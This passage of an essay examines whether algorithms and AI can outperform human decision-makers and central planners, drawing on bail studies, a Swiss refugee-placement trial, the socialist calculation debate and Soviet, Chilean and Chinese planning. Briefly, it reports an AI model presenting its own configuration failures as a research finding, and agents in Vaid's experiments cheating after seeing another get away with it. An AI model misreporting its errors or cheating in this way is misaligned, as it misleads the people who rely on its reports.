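By their estimates, the algorithm could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed appearances. The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

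Some of this gain may come from applying a rule consistently rather than from AI. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would do. Following its predictions produced better results than the judges' actual decisions, though not as good as the risk algorithm's. The model reproduced only the judges' own habits, so its advantage must have come from applying them more consistently.

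Psychologists had found the same thing long before machine learning. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons between expert judgement and mechanical prediction in medicine and psychology. They found the mechanical methods, most of them simple statistical formulas, about 10 per cent more accurate on average. For bail, Jongbin Jung and colleagues later found that a rule using only a defendant's age and number of past missed court appearances did nearly as well as much more complex models. But a rule can also make the same mistake repeatedly, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it.

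### What judges did with the scores

The New York result comes from a simulation of what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. When courts gave judges risk scores, the results were much less impressive.

In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases increased only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed appearances did not fall. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that showing a judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis of that trial, by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others, found that the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions.

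That last finding doesn't necessarily contradict the New York study, because the two algorithms were quite different. The Wisconsin score came from a short checklist designed for national use, while the New York researchers trained a detailed model on local records. Algorithms differ too much for the general claim that they beat judges to be true or false.

Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner reported in 2009 on a trial in Swiss job centres in which half the caseworkers received a statistical prediction of which programme would help each unemployed person most. The caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the predictions.

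Better predictions improve decisions only if they change the right ones. Suppose always following an algorithm would prevent 24 of every 100 missed appearances. If judges follow it in a random half of the cases where they disagree with it, they prevent about 12. If they override it mainly when it is right, they could prevent none. Supporters of deference see this as an argument for removing the judge.

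But a judge may have good reasons to override a score. A defendant who is slightly more likely to miss a hearing may also be the only person looking after her two children. The algorithm's objective does not include the children's welfare, so releasing their mother may be the better decision even though it is worse by that objective.

### Placing refugees

The most informative recent trial comes from Switzerland, where the federal migration authority assigns each refugee to one of 26 cantons. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoMatch, a tool that predicts how much each refugee would work in each canton. It then recommends placements that maximise total expected employment within the quotas for each canton and nationality.

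Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly divided about 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, into two equal groups. One group received GeoMatch's recommendation. The other received a recommendation for a canton drawn at random within identical quotas, which is close to how the authority had placed such people before. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation they had received. Because the quotas were the same, GeoMatch could not succeed just by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

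The main outcome was the share of the first three years that adults spent in work:

| Year of placement | Without GeoMatch | Gain from GeoMatch (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| 2021–2023 | 22.0% | 2.7 | 0.39 to 5.03 |
| 2022–2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 |

The overall gain is about 10 per cent, or roughly 24 extra days of work per adult over three years, though its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The gain for 2022–2023 is larger, about 17 per cent, and more certain. The effect also grew with time. After three years, 47.7 per cent of cases in the comparison group had an adult in work, and the share was 5.2 percentage points higher with GeoMatch.

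In 2020 and 2021 the tool had no detectable effect. It still steered people towards the cantons it ranked highest, but its highest rankings no longer predicted who would find work. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic had changed the job market too much for a model trained on earlier years. Their explanation is plausible, and they had warned of the problem before they saw the results, though they had not originally planned to compare the periods.

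Even the smaller gain, 0.7 extra months of work per adult, would return about 27 Swiss francs to the government for every franc spent running the tool. The researchers assume a running cost of 50 francs per adult and estimate that each extra month of work is worth 1,950 francs to the government in lower benefit payments and added revenue. The return excludes the refugees' own earnings and the cost of developing the tool.

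The Swiss trial's results were also well below the gains of 40 to 70 per cent suggested by earlier tests on historical data, which the Immigration Policy Lab (2019), the developer of GeoMatch, had reported. The Swiss version had to work without data on education or past jobs, under strict quotas, and with methods that the researchers kept unchanged for the trial, so a newer version might do better. Still, real gains are likely to be smaller than the simulated ones in government proposals.

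### What the Swiss trial compared

The officers could reject any recommendation, but they accepted 97 per cent of them. About half the recommendations were random, so officers must have accepted at least 94 per cent of the random ones too. Although officially they only consulted the software, in practice they deferred to whichever canton it recommended. This is understandable, since the authority places applicants without meeting them. The job-centre caseworkers did meet their clients, and perhaps trusted their own impressions more.

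The trial therefore compared GeoMatch with a lottery, not with careful choices by well-informed people or with a simple rule, such as sending French speakers to French-speaking cantons where the quotas allowed. GeoMatch clearly made better use of information than the lottery, which used almost none, but nobody knows how much of the gain a simple rule would have produced.

The migration authority chose months in employment as the objective and considers refugees' preferences only in narrow exceptions such as close family ties. A refugee might prefer to live near friends and find work a little later. The lottery did not account for such preferences either, so GeoMatch did not take away a choice refugees had before. But improving a placement system by one measure can make it easier to forget that nobody asked refugees what they wanted.

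Small changes to the objective can also move large benefits between groups. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023) gives an example with two people and one place in each of two towns. One person has a 70 per cent chance of work in the first town and 40 per cent in the second. The other has 68 and 39 per cent. Sending the first person to the better town gives 1.09 expected jobs, and the reverse gives 1.08. A system that maximises employment will always make the first assignment, so if the two people belong to different groups, one group will keep getting the better town for a gain of 0.01 expected jobs. Most people would probably give up that gain to share the good places more fairly, but the system's assignments will stay the same unless someone changes its objective.

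### Work without a clear target

Each system described so far had one narrow task. A government that wants AI agents to run whole services, as the United Arab Emirates does, needs more general systems, and the evidence for those is less favourable.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested whether AI could do its staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for employees. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Every output would have needed revision or rejection if a person had handed it in.

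In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A system that made the same kind of error while running a water authority might mistake a broken gauge for a drought and cut the supply to farms.

Newer models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in November, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Leading such an index therefore does not show that a model is ready to do a ministry's work.

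These few tasks come from one research institute and may be harder or easier than a ministry's. The limits are also changing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step.

### When algorithms have the advantage

Algorithms do best where people agree on the goal, can measure the outcome and learn quickly whether a decision worked. Electricity dispatch meets all three conditions. Almost everyone wants reliable, cheap power, meters record the result, and an operator who recalculates every five minutes does so more than 100,000 times a year. A software error tends to show up soon, and engineers can correct it before it affects many decisions.

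The results of refugee placement can be measured, but only slowly. The authority retrained GeoMatch about every three months, but the newest complete three-year employment records always came from people who had arrived at least three years earlier, when the job market may have been different. Shorter measures, such as employment after six months, would give faster feedback but might mislead, since GeoMatch's advantage hardly showed in the first year.

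In bail decisions, no one can observe whether a person held in jail would have come to their hearing. People also disagree about how many missed hearings detention must prevent to justify jailing someone who would have come back. More computing power can't settle that disagreement, or how the water authority should choose between towns, orchards and grain farms. Once the valley has chosen its priorities, though, software may well be the best way to carry them out.

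Before handing over the gates, the authority could test more than its engineers and the software on past summers. It could add a published formula, and the engineers with the software's advice. Suppose the average losses to farms came out as follows:

| Who decides | Average loss per dry summer |
|---|---|
| Engineers alone | $12 million |
| Engineers with the software's advice | $10 million |
| Published formula | $9 million |
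| Software alone | $8 million |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its software cuts losses by a third, but the farmers could get three-quarters of that saving by consistently following any sensible rule, such as a formula they can read, check and argue about. Deferring to the software would save them the remaining $1 million, provided the next dry summer resembles past ones.

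## Can a central system know enough?

Software can dispatch power stations or place refugees because people give it a goal, a list of options and data about each option. To allocate a whole country's resources, an AI system would need all this for millions of products, most of which go into making other products. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central body could know that much, in what is called the socialist calculation debate. The debate started over public ownership, but much of it applies to any central allocator.

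### Why planners need prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) by imagining a state that owned every factory, mine and machine. Its citizens could still trade consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes, so those goods would have prices. But nobody would buy or sell steel or machine tools, and Mises thought that without prices for them the state could not tell whether it was using them well.

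One of his examples was a new railway. Suppose one route takes 10,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, and another takes 14,000 tonnes and 1.5 million hours. If steel costs $1,000 a tonne and labour $20 an hour, the second route is cheaper, at $44 million against $50 million. If steel costs $3,000 a tonne, the first is cheaper, at $70 million against $72 million. A planner who knows only the tonnes and hours can't tell which route wastes less.

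The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices without a real market. A central board would set a price for steel and tell factory managers to treat it as fixed. The board would raise the price if managers asked for more steel than there was, and lower it if steel piled up. A water authority could do the same. If towns and farms request 90 million cubic metres at 10 cents each, and the reservoir can release only 80 million, the authority tries 15 cents, then 20, until requests fall to 80 million, without having to find out what each farm grows.

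Finding the right price is harder in a whole economy. Factories keep ordering steel at the wrong price while the board searches for the right one, and a steel shortage causes shortages of everything made with it. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, raise this objection even though they defend socialist planning.

By 1967 Lange thought computers had removed the difficulty. In *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he compared the market to a computing device from before the age of electronics. But he still expected shops to keep selling consumer goods at market prices, and he thought some economic problems might be too large for any computer.

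### Scattered knowledge

Friedrich Hayek thought the equations were a distraction, because anyone who writes them down assumes that somebody knows all the numbers in them. He argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody ever does, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little. Economists call this the knowledge problem.

Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but his argument concerned local facts, such as which ships are about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. These facts change quickly, and official statistics leave them out by combining things that differ in place and quality. A ministry may know that the country has 500 idle trucks without knowing that one of them is refrigerated and parked next to a dairy. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot"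 has to make the decisions that depend on such facts.

That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided enough of this information. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive. Thousands of manufacturers then use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know that the mine closed.

Economists have given two accounts of this debate. In the older one, Lange won by showing that planners could find the right prices. In the newer one, Lange solved the problem for an economy that doesn't change, while Mises and Hayek were asking how people discover what to do when things change. Cottrell and Cockshott reject both accounts. They think calculation was a real obstacle to planning, and that computers have removed it.

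### Calculating a price

Meanwhile, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had found that planners could calculate prices instead of searching for them. In 1939, while helping a plywood trust divide different kinds of wood among its machines, he worked out a general method for getting the most from limited resources, now called linear programming. The solution includes a "shadow price" for each scarce resource, which is the value of one more unit.

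In the earlier example, the region needs 900 megawatts and its two cheaper power stations are at full capacity. One more megawatt would have to come from the third station, which costs $70 a megawatt-hour to run, so the shadow price of electricity is $70 a megawatt-hour. Adding a megawatt of capacity to the cheapest station, which costs $20 a megawatt-hour, would save $50 an hour. A planner can see from these figures where to invest, and nobody had to buy or sell anything to produce them.

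Kantorovich's method solves Mises's railway problem in theory, but it weakens Hayek's argument much less. Hayek had already accepted that a single mind with all the data could solve the problem, and that it would have to use numbers like these. The method still needs someone to supply the true cost and capacity of every station.

### A plan for steel and electricity

Planners also have to allow for products that are used to make one another. The standard method, input-output planning, comes from the work of the economist Wassily Leontief. In a simple example with two industries, making each unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 of electricity, and making each unit of electricity takes 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 of electricity. Households and other final users want 50 units of steel and 30 of electricity.

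Producing 50 and 30 would not be enough, because that production itself uses up 19 units of steel and 23 of electricity. Producing the extra 19 and 23 uses another 10.7 and 9.9, and so on in smaller and smaller rounds. To find the total directly, let *x* stand for the outputs, *d* for the final demands and *A* for the table of input requirements. The industries themselves use *Ax*, so

*x* = *Ax* + *d*, and therefore *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*

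Here *I* is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1. Written out for the two industries, the equations are:

steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × electricity + 50

electricity = 0.4 × steel + 0.1 × electricity + 30

The solution is 90 units of steel and 73.3 of electricity. Steelmakers use 18 units of the steel and power stations use 22, which leaves the 50 that final users want.

Cottrell and Cockshott considered an economy with 10 million products, an estimate for the Soviet Union. They calculated that the textbook method of solving the equations would take a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. Approximating the answer in repeated rounds would cut this to about three years. But most products need few others as direct inputs, so nearly all the entries in *A* are zero. If the computer skips the zeros, and each product has about 100 direct inputs, the calculation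 takes 17 minutes. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), Samothrakis solved the equations for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds on a desktop computer.

Real planning also includes harder problems, such as when to build a dam that is useless until someone finishes it. But raw computing power is no longer a good objection to plans of this kind. Bad data are another matter. Suppose the steelmakers report needing 0.5 units of electricity per unit of steel instead of 0.4, so that they will have some to spare:

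| | Steel | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand | 50 | 30 |
| Planned output with the true figure (0.4) | 90 | 73.3 |
| Planned output with the false report (0.5) | 94.7 | 86.0 |

The steelmakers now receive 9.5 more units of electricity than they use, which is almost a third of what all the final users get. An honest mistake can also do damage. If steel really takes 0.5 units of electricity but the planner's table still lists 0.4, the industries take what they need and final users get 21 units instead of 30. The computer solves the equations correctly in both cases, so a faster one would give the same answers.

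Supporters of planning have mostly worked on collecting data quickly. Cottrell and Cockshott propose a national network of computers that hold each enterprise's production figures. Samothrakis would have factories update their figures daily, with managers answering questions such as how much milk it takes to make a pound of cheese. He assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating, but the steelmakers in the example do not.

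### Knowledge that people can't write down

AI may change the debate because it can gather knowledge as well as calculate. Much of what people on the spot know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't easily put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns a growing share of this knowledge into data that a headquarters can store and copy. For example, AI can learn an expert's habits from transcripts of her work. It also lets a headquarters take in far more information at once.

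Their model is about whether a chain's headquarters or its local managers should own its cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. A headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them better. If the manager's knowledge can't be passed on, local ownership is better in the model, which is Hayek's conclusion. If AI can copy that knowledge, headquarters can own the café and also know how to run it.

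In the model, central ownership is certain to do better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of. *λ* is how many times as valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and *α* is the share of that effort's value a manager could get without headquarters. Suppose there are ten cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of five cafés, coordination has to make extra effort about 2.5 times as valuable. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, 1.25 times is enough.

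Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

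Most of this happened before modern AI, and chains may have grown for other reasons, such as cheap imports. Walmart also plans inside a market, where it can compare suppliers' prices and loses customers to other shops if it stocks the wrong things. Its success shows that a very large organisation can plan centrally, but not that a state could do so without those prices and competitors.

Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also decentralize decisions. In a franchise, local staff often follow a manual, while headquarters has the tacit skills in marketing and supply. An independent restaurant with good AI might forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does, and so have less need for a headquarters. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers did. He doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about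 Hayek and socialism.

A field study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond fits Goldfarb's view at least as well. It covered more than 5,000 customer-support workers, many of whom received an AI assistant that had learned from past conversations. With the assistant, workers solved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and less experienced workers gained most. The software had picked up some of the best workers' tacit knowledge, but it passed this on to their colleagues, who continued to serve customers. So even when AI can copy local knowledge, who uses that knowledge depends on who controls the systems and on laws about data and competition.

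### A planner beats a market in a simulation

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) presents a benchmark that compares a planner with a market in a simulated economy of 150 industries. The planner receives slightly inaccurate figures for demand, solves the input-output equations and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms change their output as prices rise and fall. A separate program then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality and pollution. Over ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.102 and the market's was 0.307.

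Fernández Salguero warns that several design choices favour the planner. The planner sets a target for every industry, while the program assigns firms to industries at random and never lets them move. With 140 firms and 150 industries, about 59 industries will have no firm on average, and in one typical run 61 (41 per cent) had none. Real entrepreneurs would see the high prices in those industries and move in.

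The planner also has the full table of input requirements. The firms never use this table, which helps them in one way because they can produce without buying inputs. The planner is instructed to meet at least 94 per cent of the demand for essential goods where capacity allows, while the market has no public reserves or emergency purchasing. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, whatever the planner does.

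The scoring is also flawed because it counts everything an industry makes as available to final users. In the steel example, it would count all 90 units towards a demand for 50, although the two industries use up 40 of them.

The benchmark's test of honest reporting is easy. Everyone in it exaggerates their needs by at least 15 per cent, and an auditor who already has a good estimate of the true needs catches 91 per cent of the exaggerators. Real steelmakers would look for the largest exaggeration that the auditor was likely to miss.

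So the planner's win is weak evidence that planning beats markets. The benchmark is better evidence for the narrower claim that computation is not the main obstacle, since solving the linear equations for an economy of 2,600 industries took about a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero suggests a fairer test, in which planners and firms face the same technology, learn only what someone in their position could learn, and pay for the information they gather.

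### If AI could observe almost everything

If a future system had a sensor on every machine and a record of every sale, Hayek's complaint about statistics would mostly no longer apply, because a system that tracks each truck would not have to lump trucks together. Several other difficulties would remain.

**Honest reports.** A meter on the steelworks stops the steelmakers from inventing a figure for their electricity use, but it measures only what they use, which may be more than they need. If next year's allowance depends on this year's use, they have a reason to waste some, much as Soviet factories hid how much they could produce to avoid higher targets. Replacing the managers with local AI agents might not help, since the agents in Vaid's experiments often cheated once they saw another agent get away with it.

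A central system can give people a reason to be honest. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where computing happens. In an auction, for example, the bidders have the information and a central auctioneer does the computing. Suppose three farmers want one extra allotment of water, which is worth $10,000, $7,000 and $4,000 to them. Each makes a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all bid honestly, the first farmer wins and pays $7,000. The second could win by bidding $11,000, but she would pay $10,000 for water worth $7,000 to her. Bidding the true value is each farmer's best choice, whatever the others do, provided they don't collude.

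Many electricity grids already combine central computing with bids. Power companies name their prices, dispatch software selects which stations to run, and each of those stations earns the shadow price. If the region needs the $70 station and its owner claims a cost of $90, the price rises by $20 for each of the 900 megawatts, which adds $18,000 an hour. Companies manipulated California's electricity market in 2000 and 2001. Strategic reporting is therefore a problem for markets as well as planners, and it is a better argument for competition and audits than against central computing.

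Hayek thought that only individuals know how much their various aims matter to them. An AI with years of shopping records might predict a family's next order better than the family could. It is less likely to predict a choice that nobody in the family has faced, because people may form some preferences only by choosing. A woman may find out how much she values living near her sister only when she has to turn down a better job to do it.

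Samothrakis replies that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, and that these change slowly enough to forecast. The argument is convincing for bread but much less so for homes, careers or music. The shopping records also exist only because people chose what to buy and paid for it. If an AI replaced shops with deliveries of whatever it predicted people would want, it would soon learn mainly from their reactions to its own decisions, and they might adjust their wishes to what arrived.

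The simplest solution is to let people keep choosing what to buy in shops. Lange did this, and Cottrell and Cockshott also let consumers' choices guide what the planners produce. The objection about preferences is strong against an AI that decides what each household gets, but weak against one that plans production around what people buy.

A planner has no record of demand for a product that nobody has made. Lange noted that the television industry had created the demand for television sets, and he concluded that governments should plan long-term investment because today's prices reflect only today's conditions. But a planner's data also reflect only today's conditions. Somebody has to guess what people might want, make it and see whether they buy it.

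Cottrell and Cockshott would set aside part of society's labour for such experiments and have two or more agencies allocate it. Suppose any one funder recognises a good idea 30 per cent of the time. A single agency would then miss 70 per cent of good ideas, and two independent agencies would miss 49 per cent. Twenty independent investors would miss fewer than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰ is about 0.0008). They would also fund more bad ideas, and their advantage would disappear if they all relied on the same AI model.

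This is an argument for many funders, whether public or private. Mises went further, arguing that only people with their own fortunes at stake would judge investments well. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that the prospect of prestige or demotion is enough. Venture capital managers mostly invest other people's money but usually take a share of the profits, which suggests that investors need some financial stake in the outcome, but not their own fortunes at risk.

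The equations for steel and electricity take the final demands of 50 and 30 as given. In a real plan, someone would have to decide how much steel should go to hospitals and how much to tanks, and people may disagree about that. Perfect data about every factory would not settle the disagreement, and the shadow prices would depend on the decision.

Markets don't settle it well either, because they give more weight to people with more money. Mises also conceded that money calculations leave out some things, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. He thought people should weigh such things directly.

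Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, observes that no equivalent of the price system gathers the scattered knowledge people need for ethical decisions. In a software company, an engineer may know that a system keeps deleted data for three days, while a manager knows which customers this could harm, and neither connects the two facts. An AI system that reads both people's documents might connect them better than a market or a committee would. The system would inform a decision about values, but someone would still have to make that decision.

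### Central computing with local choices

These difficulties make a strong case against an AI that replaces markets, local decisions and politics all at once, but a much weaker one against a central system that works with shops, auctions, independent funders and an elected body that sets its goals. Followers of Hayek could fairly reply that anyone who proposes such a system has conceded most of what he wanted, since he opposed a single plan for the whole economy and thought that everybody plans in some sense. But they would have to concede in turn that a central computer can do far more within this arrangement than Hayek had reason to expect in 1945.

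The valley's water software would need only a modest version of this arrangement. It can measure the reservoir and forecast the rain better than any farmer, but it can't easily detect how much each farmer would gain from more water. Suppose one grain farmer would earn just 5 cents from another cubic metre this week, because her pump has failed, while an orchard owner would earn 50 cents. If the authority lets them trade, and she sells at 20 cents, she gains 15 cents and he gains 30, and neither has to tell the authority about pumps or profits. The authority would still have to set the original shares and block sales that harmed people downstream. The valley's voters might also want to decide whether the orchards may buy so much water that grain farming ends.

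## What the record of technocratic planning shows

Governments have put technical experts in charge of steel output, birth rates, rice harvests and fire stations, and the results have ranged from dreadful to excellent. Each result is easier to understand if we know what the planners tried to maximise, what their model left out, who could object, and how anyone found the mistakes.

### Soviet output targets

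From the late 1920s, Soviet planners set output quotas, and ministries divided them among factories and farms. Industrial quotas were mostly in roubles at fixed prices, while those for food and timber were in weight or volume. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites earlier research which found that a factory director who fell 1 per cent short in a month lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary.

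Soviet quotas left out most of what makes output useful. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted as finished 36 blocks of flats that lacked floors, plaster, water, drainage and heating, and in some cases a roof. The city executive had shared out a bonus of a million roubles for the previous year's building plan, which it had illegally reduced and still failed to complete properly.

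Harrison studied 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 Communist Party investigations from 1943 to 1962. Where the records included a figure, the average fraud hid a shortfall of 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the investigations. These were probably among the more serious cases, since Soviet émigrés mostly said that small deceptions were common and large ones were too dangerous.

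A supplier usually needed its customer, and often its superiors, to go along with a lie. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory reported that it had met its August quota, which it did not meet until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44 per cent short for that month too. The regional party secretary, who was responsible for the same figures, told the director to catch up quietly. The factory then won third prize in a national competition, and the lie was probably exposed because workers who knew the truth complained about the prize.

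In the late 1950s the party's control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year from people with complaints and investigated about 1,000 of them. But whistle-blowers often accused their own bosses, who retaliated. The biggest scandal began in 1958, when Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption and the province of Riazan promised to lead it. Officials slaughtered livestock on a huge scale, including horses. They also counted the same meat repeatedly as it passed between provinces, and recorded future deliveries as if they had already happened. The deception collapsed in 1961, after the promised meat failed to reach consumers. The control commission admitted that it had received warnings but had not put them together or told the leadership.

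Soviet planning could still achieve a lot when leaders wanted large amounts of something easy to count. For example, the country built more tanks than Germany during the Second World War. Better computing would have helped with some of the failures, since a national register of deliveries might have exposed the double-counted meat. But the officials who signed for flats in a building with no roof already knew about the problem without a computer.

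### The network that ministries blocked

Soviet computer scientists tried to modernise the system. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a network with a centre in Moscow, up to 200 more in other large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in workplaces. State plans would still have guided the economy, but computer models would have sped up the planning, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. On 1 October 1970 Glushkov asked the Politburo to fund the network, but the leadership approved only local information systems.

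The technology was difficult and expensive, but rivalry between government bodies also did much to stop OGAS. The network came under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. The armed forces had resisted an earlier network in 1959 because they didn't want to share information with civilian planners. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters contrasts this with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which American researchers built together with government subsidies. He told Hutchings in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the first global networks emerged because "American capitalists behaved like socialists".

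The fate of OGAS is evidence that officials who benefit from controlling information will resist giving it up, and a government that wants AI agents to work across its ministries could meet the same resistance. Because OGAS never ran, its fate is not evidence that a computerised plan would have failed.

OGAS probably would not have fixed the false reports. Software could have flagged cases where a buyer's records contradicted a seller's, but in many of the frauds the two had agreed on the same false figure. A better plan would also have worked only if people followed it. *The Wheels of A Command Economy* describes how some people who handled Soviet vehicles ignored the plan and kept the vehicles or sent them to someone else.

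### Chile's telex network

Chile's attempt got further. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) recounts how Salvador Allende's elected socialist government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies by the end of 1971 and was struggling to manage them. The government brought in Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to design a system called Cybersyn that would show where production was going wrong.

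Cybersyn had four parts. Telex machines sent figures from factories to Santiago once a day. Software on a single mainframe then checked about five measures per factory for unusual changes. The other two parts were a simulator of the whole economy and an operations room, where officials would sit in a circle of seven chairs surrounded by screens.

Beer wanted factories to keep their independence, so he planned for the software to alert a factory's own manager when a figure left its normal range. Higher officials would hear about it only if the manager hadn't fixed the problem within a set time. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that in practice his office sent the results to the state development agency without telling the managers.

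The system was at its best in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike intended to halt the economy. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where fuel and trucks were needed, sending about 2,000 messages a day. One official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers. He was not a neutral witness, but Medina also thinks the network was vital to the government. After the strike, officials used it to write a daily report on production from figures that were a few days old, where previously they had waited about six months for the figures.

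This success owed more to fast communication than to automated planning, since people read the messages and made the decisions. The telex network was the only part of Cybersyn in regular use. The simulator was still experimental, and the operations room had not become operational, when the military overthrew Allende in September 1973. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort", while admirers treat it as a lost alternative to the market. Two years of partial use during an economic crisis are not enough evidence for either view.

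According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, Fernando Flores, the engineer who had recruited Beer, concluded after the strike that even a finished Cybersyn could not deal with problems such as runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit and the possibility of violence.

### A missile scientist plans a population

China's one-child policy shows what can happen when a government is persuaded by a technical model. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) traces the policy's scientific case to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. Song's field was control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. An engineer predicts a missile's path, compares it with the intended one, and adjusts the controls. Song treated China's population similarly, with births per woman as the control.

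Song and a colleague calculated in 1980 that if women continued to have three children each, China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050. Song's group put the country's ideal population in about 2080 at 700 million or less, which would require close to one child per woman.

Population projections depend heavily on the assumed birth rate. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman. At three births, each generation is 3/2.1, or about 1.4, times as large as its parents' generation, and the grandchildren's generation is about twice as large as the grandparents'. At one birth, the grandchildren's generation is less than a quarter as large. But it is hard to predict how many children people will want. In China, births per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade.

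The model assumed that the state could set the number of births. It left out how parents' wishes change as they become richer and better educated, and what officials would have to do to people who disobeyed. In 1983 alone, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. From the late 1980s, officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotions or even their posts. Soviet factory directors had faced similar pressure to meet targets.

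Some experts objected. In 1979 Liang Zhongtang proposed allowing two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births. Two demographers later calculated that his plan could have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. One county in Shanxi province, Yicheng, adopted a two-child rule, and its population grew more slowly than the country's. But China's leaders wanted faster economic growth per person and had been considering a one-child limit since 1978, and Song gave them a scientific reason to choose it.

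Researchers still disagree about how much China's one-child policy achieved. The government has said it prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, call this figure "entirely bogus". They point out that at least 70 per cent of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before 1980, mainly through an earlier campaign that was also coercive. The official figure grew out of a study that extended the slow decline in the birth rate of the 1950s and 1960s in a straight line. This projected 28 births per thousand people in 1998, but 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 averaged only 22.

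Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, turned this comparison against the critics by calculating what it implied for China:

| Basis for comparison | What China's birth restrictions prevented |
|---|---|
| Trend of 1950–1970, continued (official study) | 338 million births, 1970–1998 |
| Vietnam (Goodkind) | 360 million people by 2015 |
| The critics' 16 countries (Goodkind) | 520 million people by 2015 |

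Goodkind attributes 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child policy itself. Whyte, Wang and Cai think Chinese fertility would have fallen faster than in the 16 countries anyway, because China's economy grew much faster. Goodkind replies that China reached very low fertility two or three decades earlier than other countries at similar incomes. All the restrictions since 1970 probably had a very large combined effect, but the one-child policy's share of it is much less certain.

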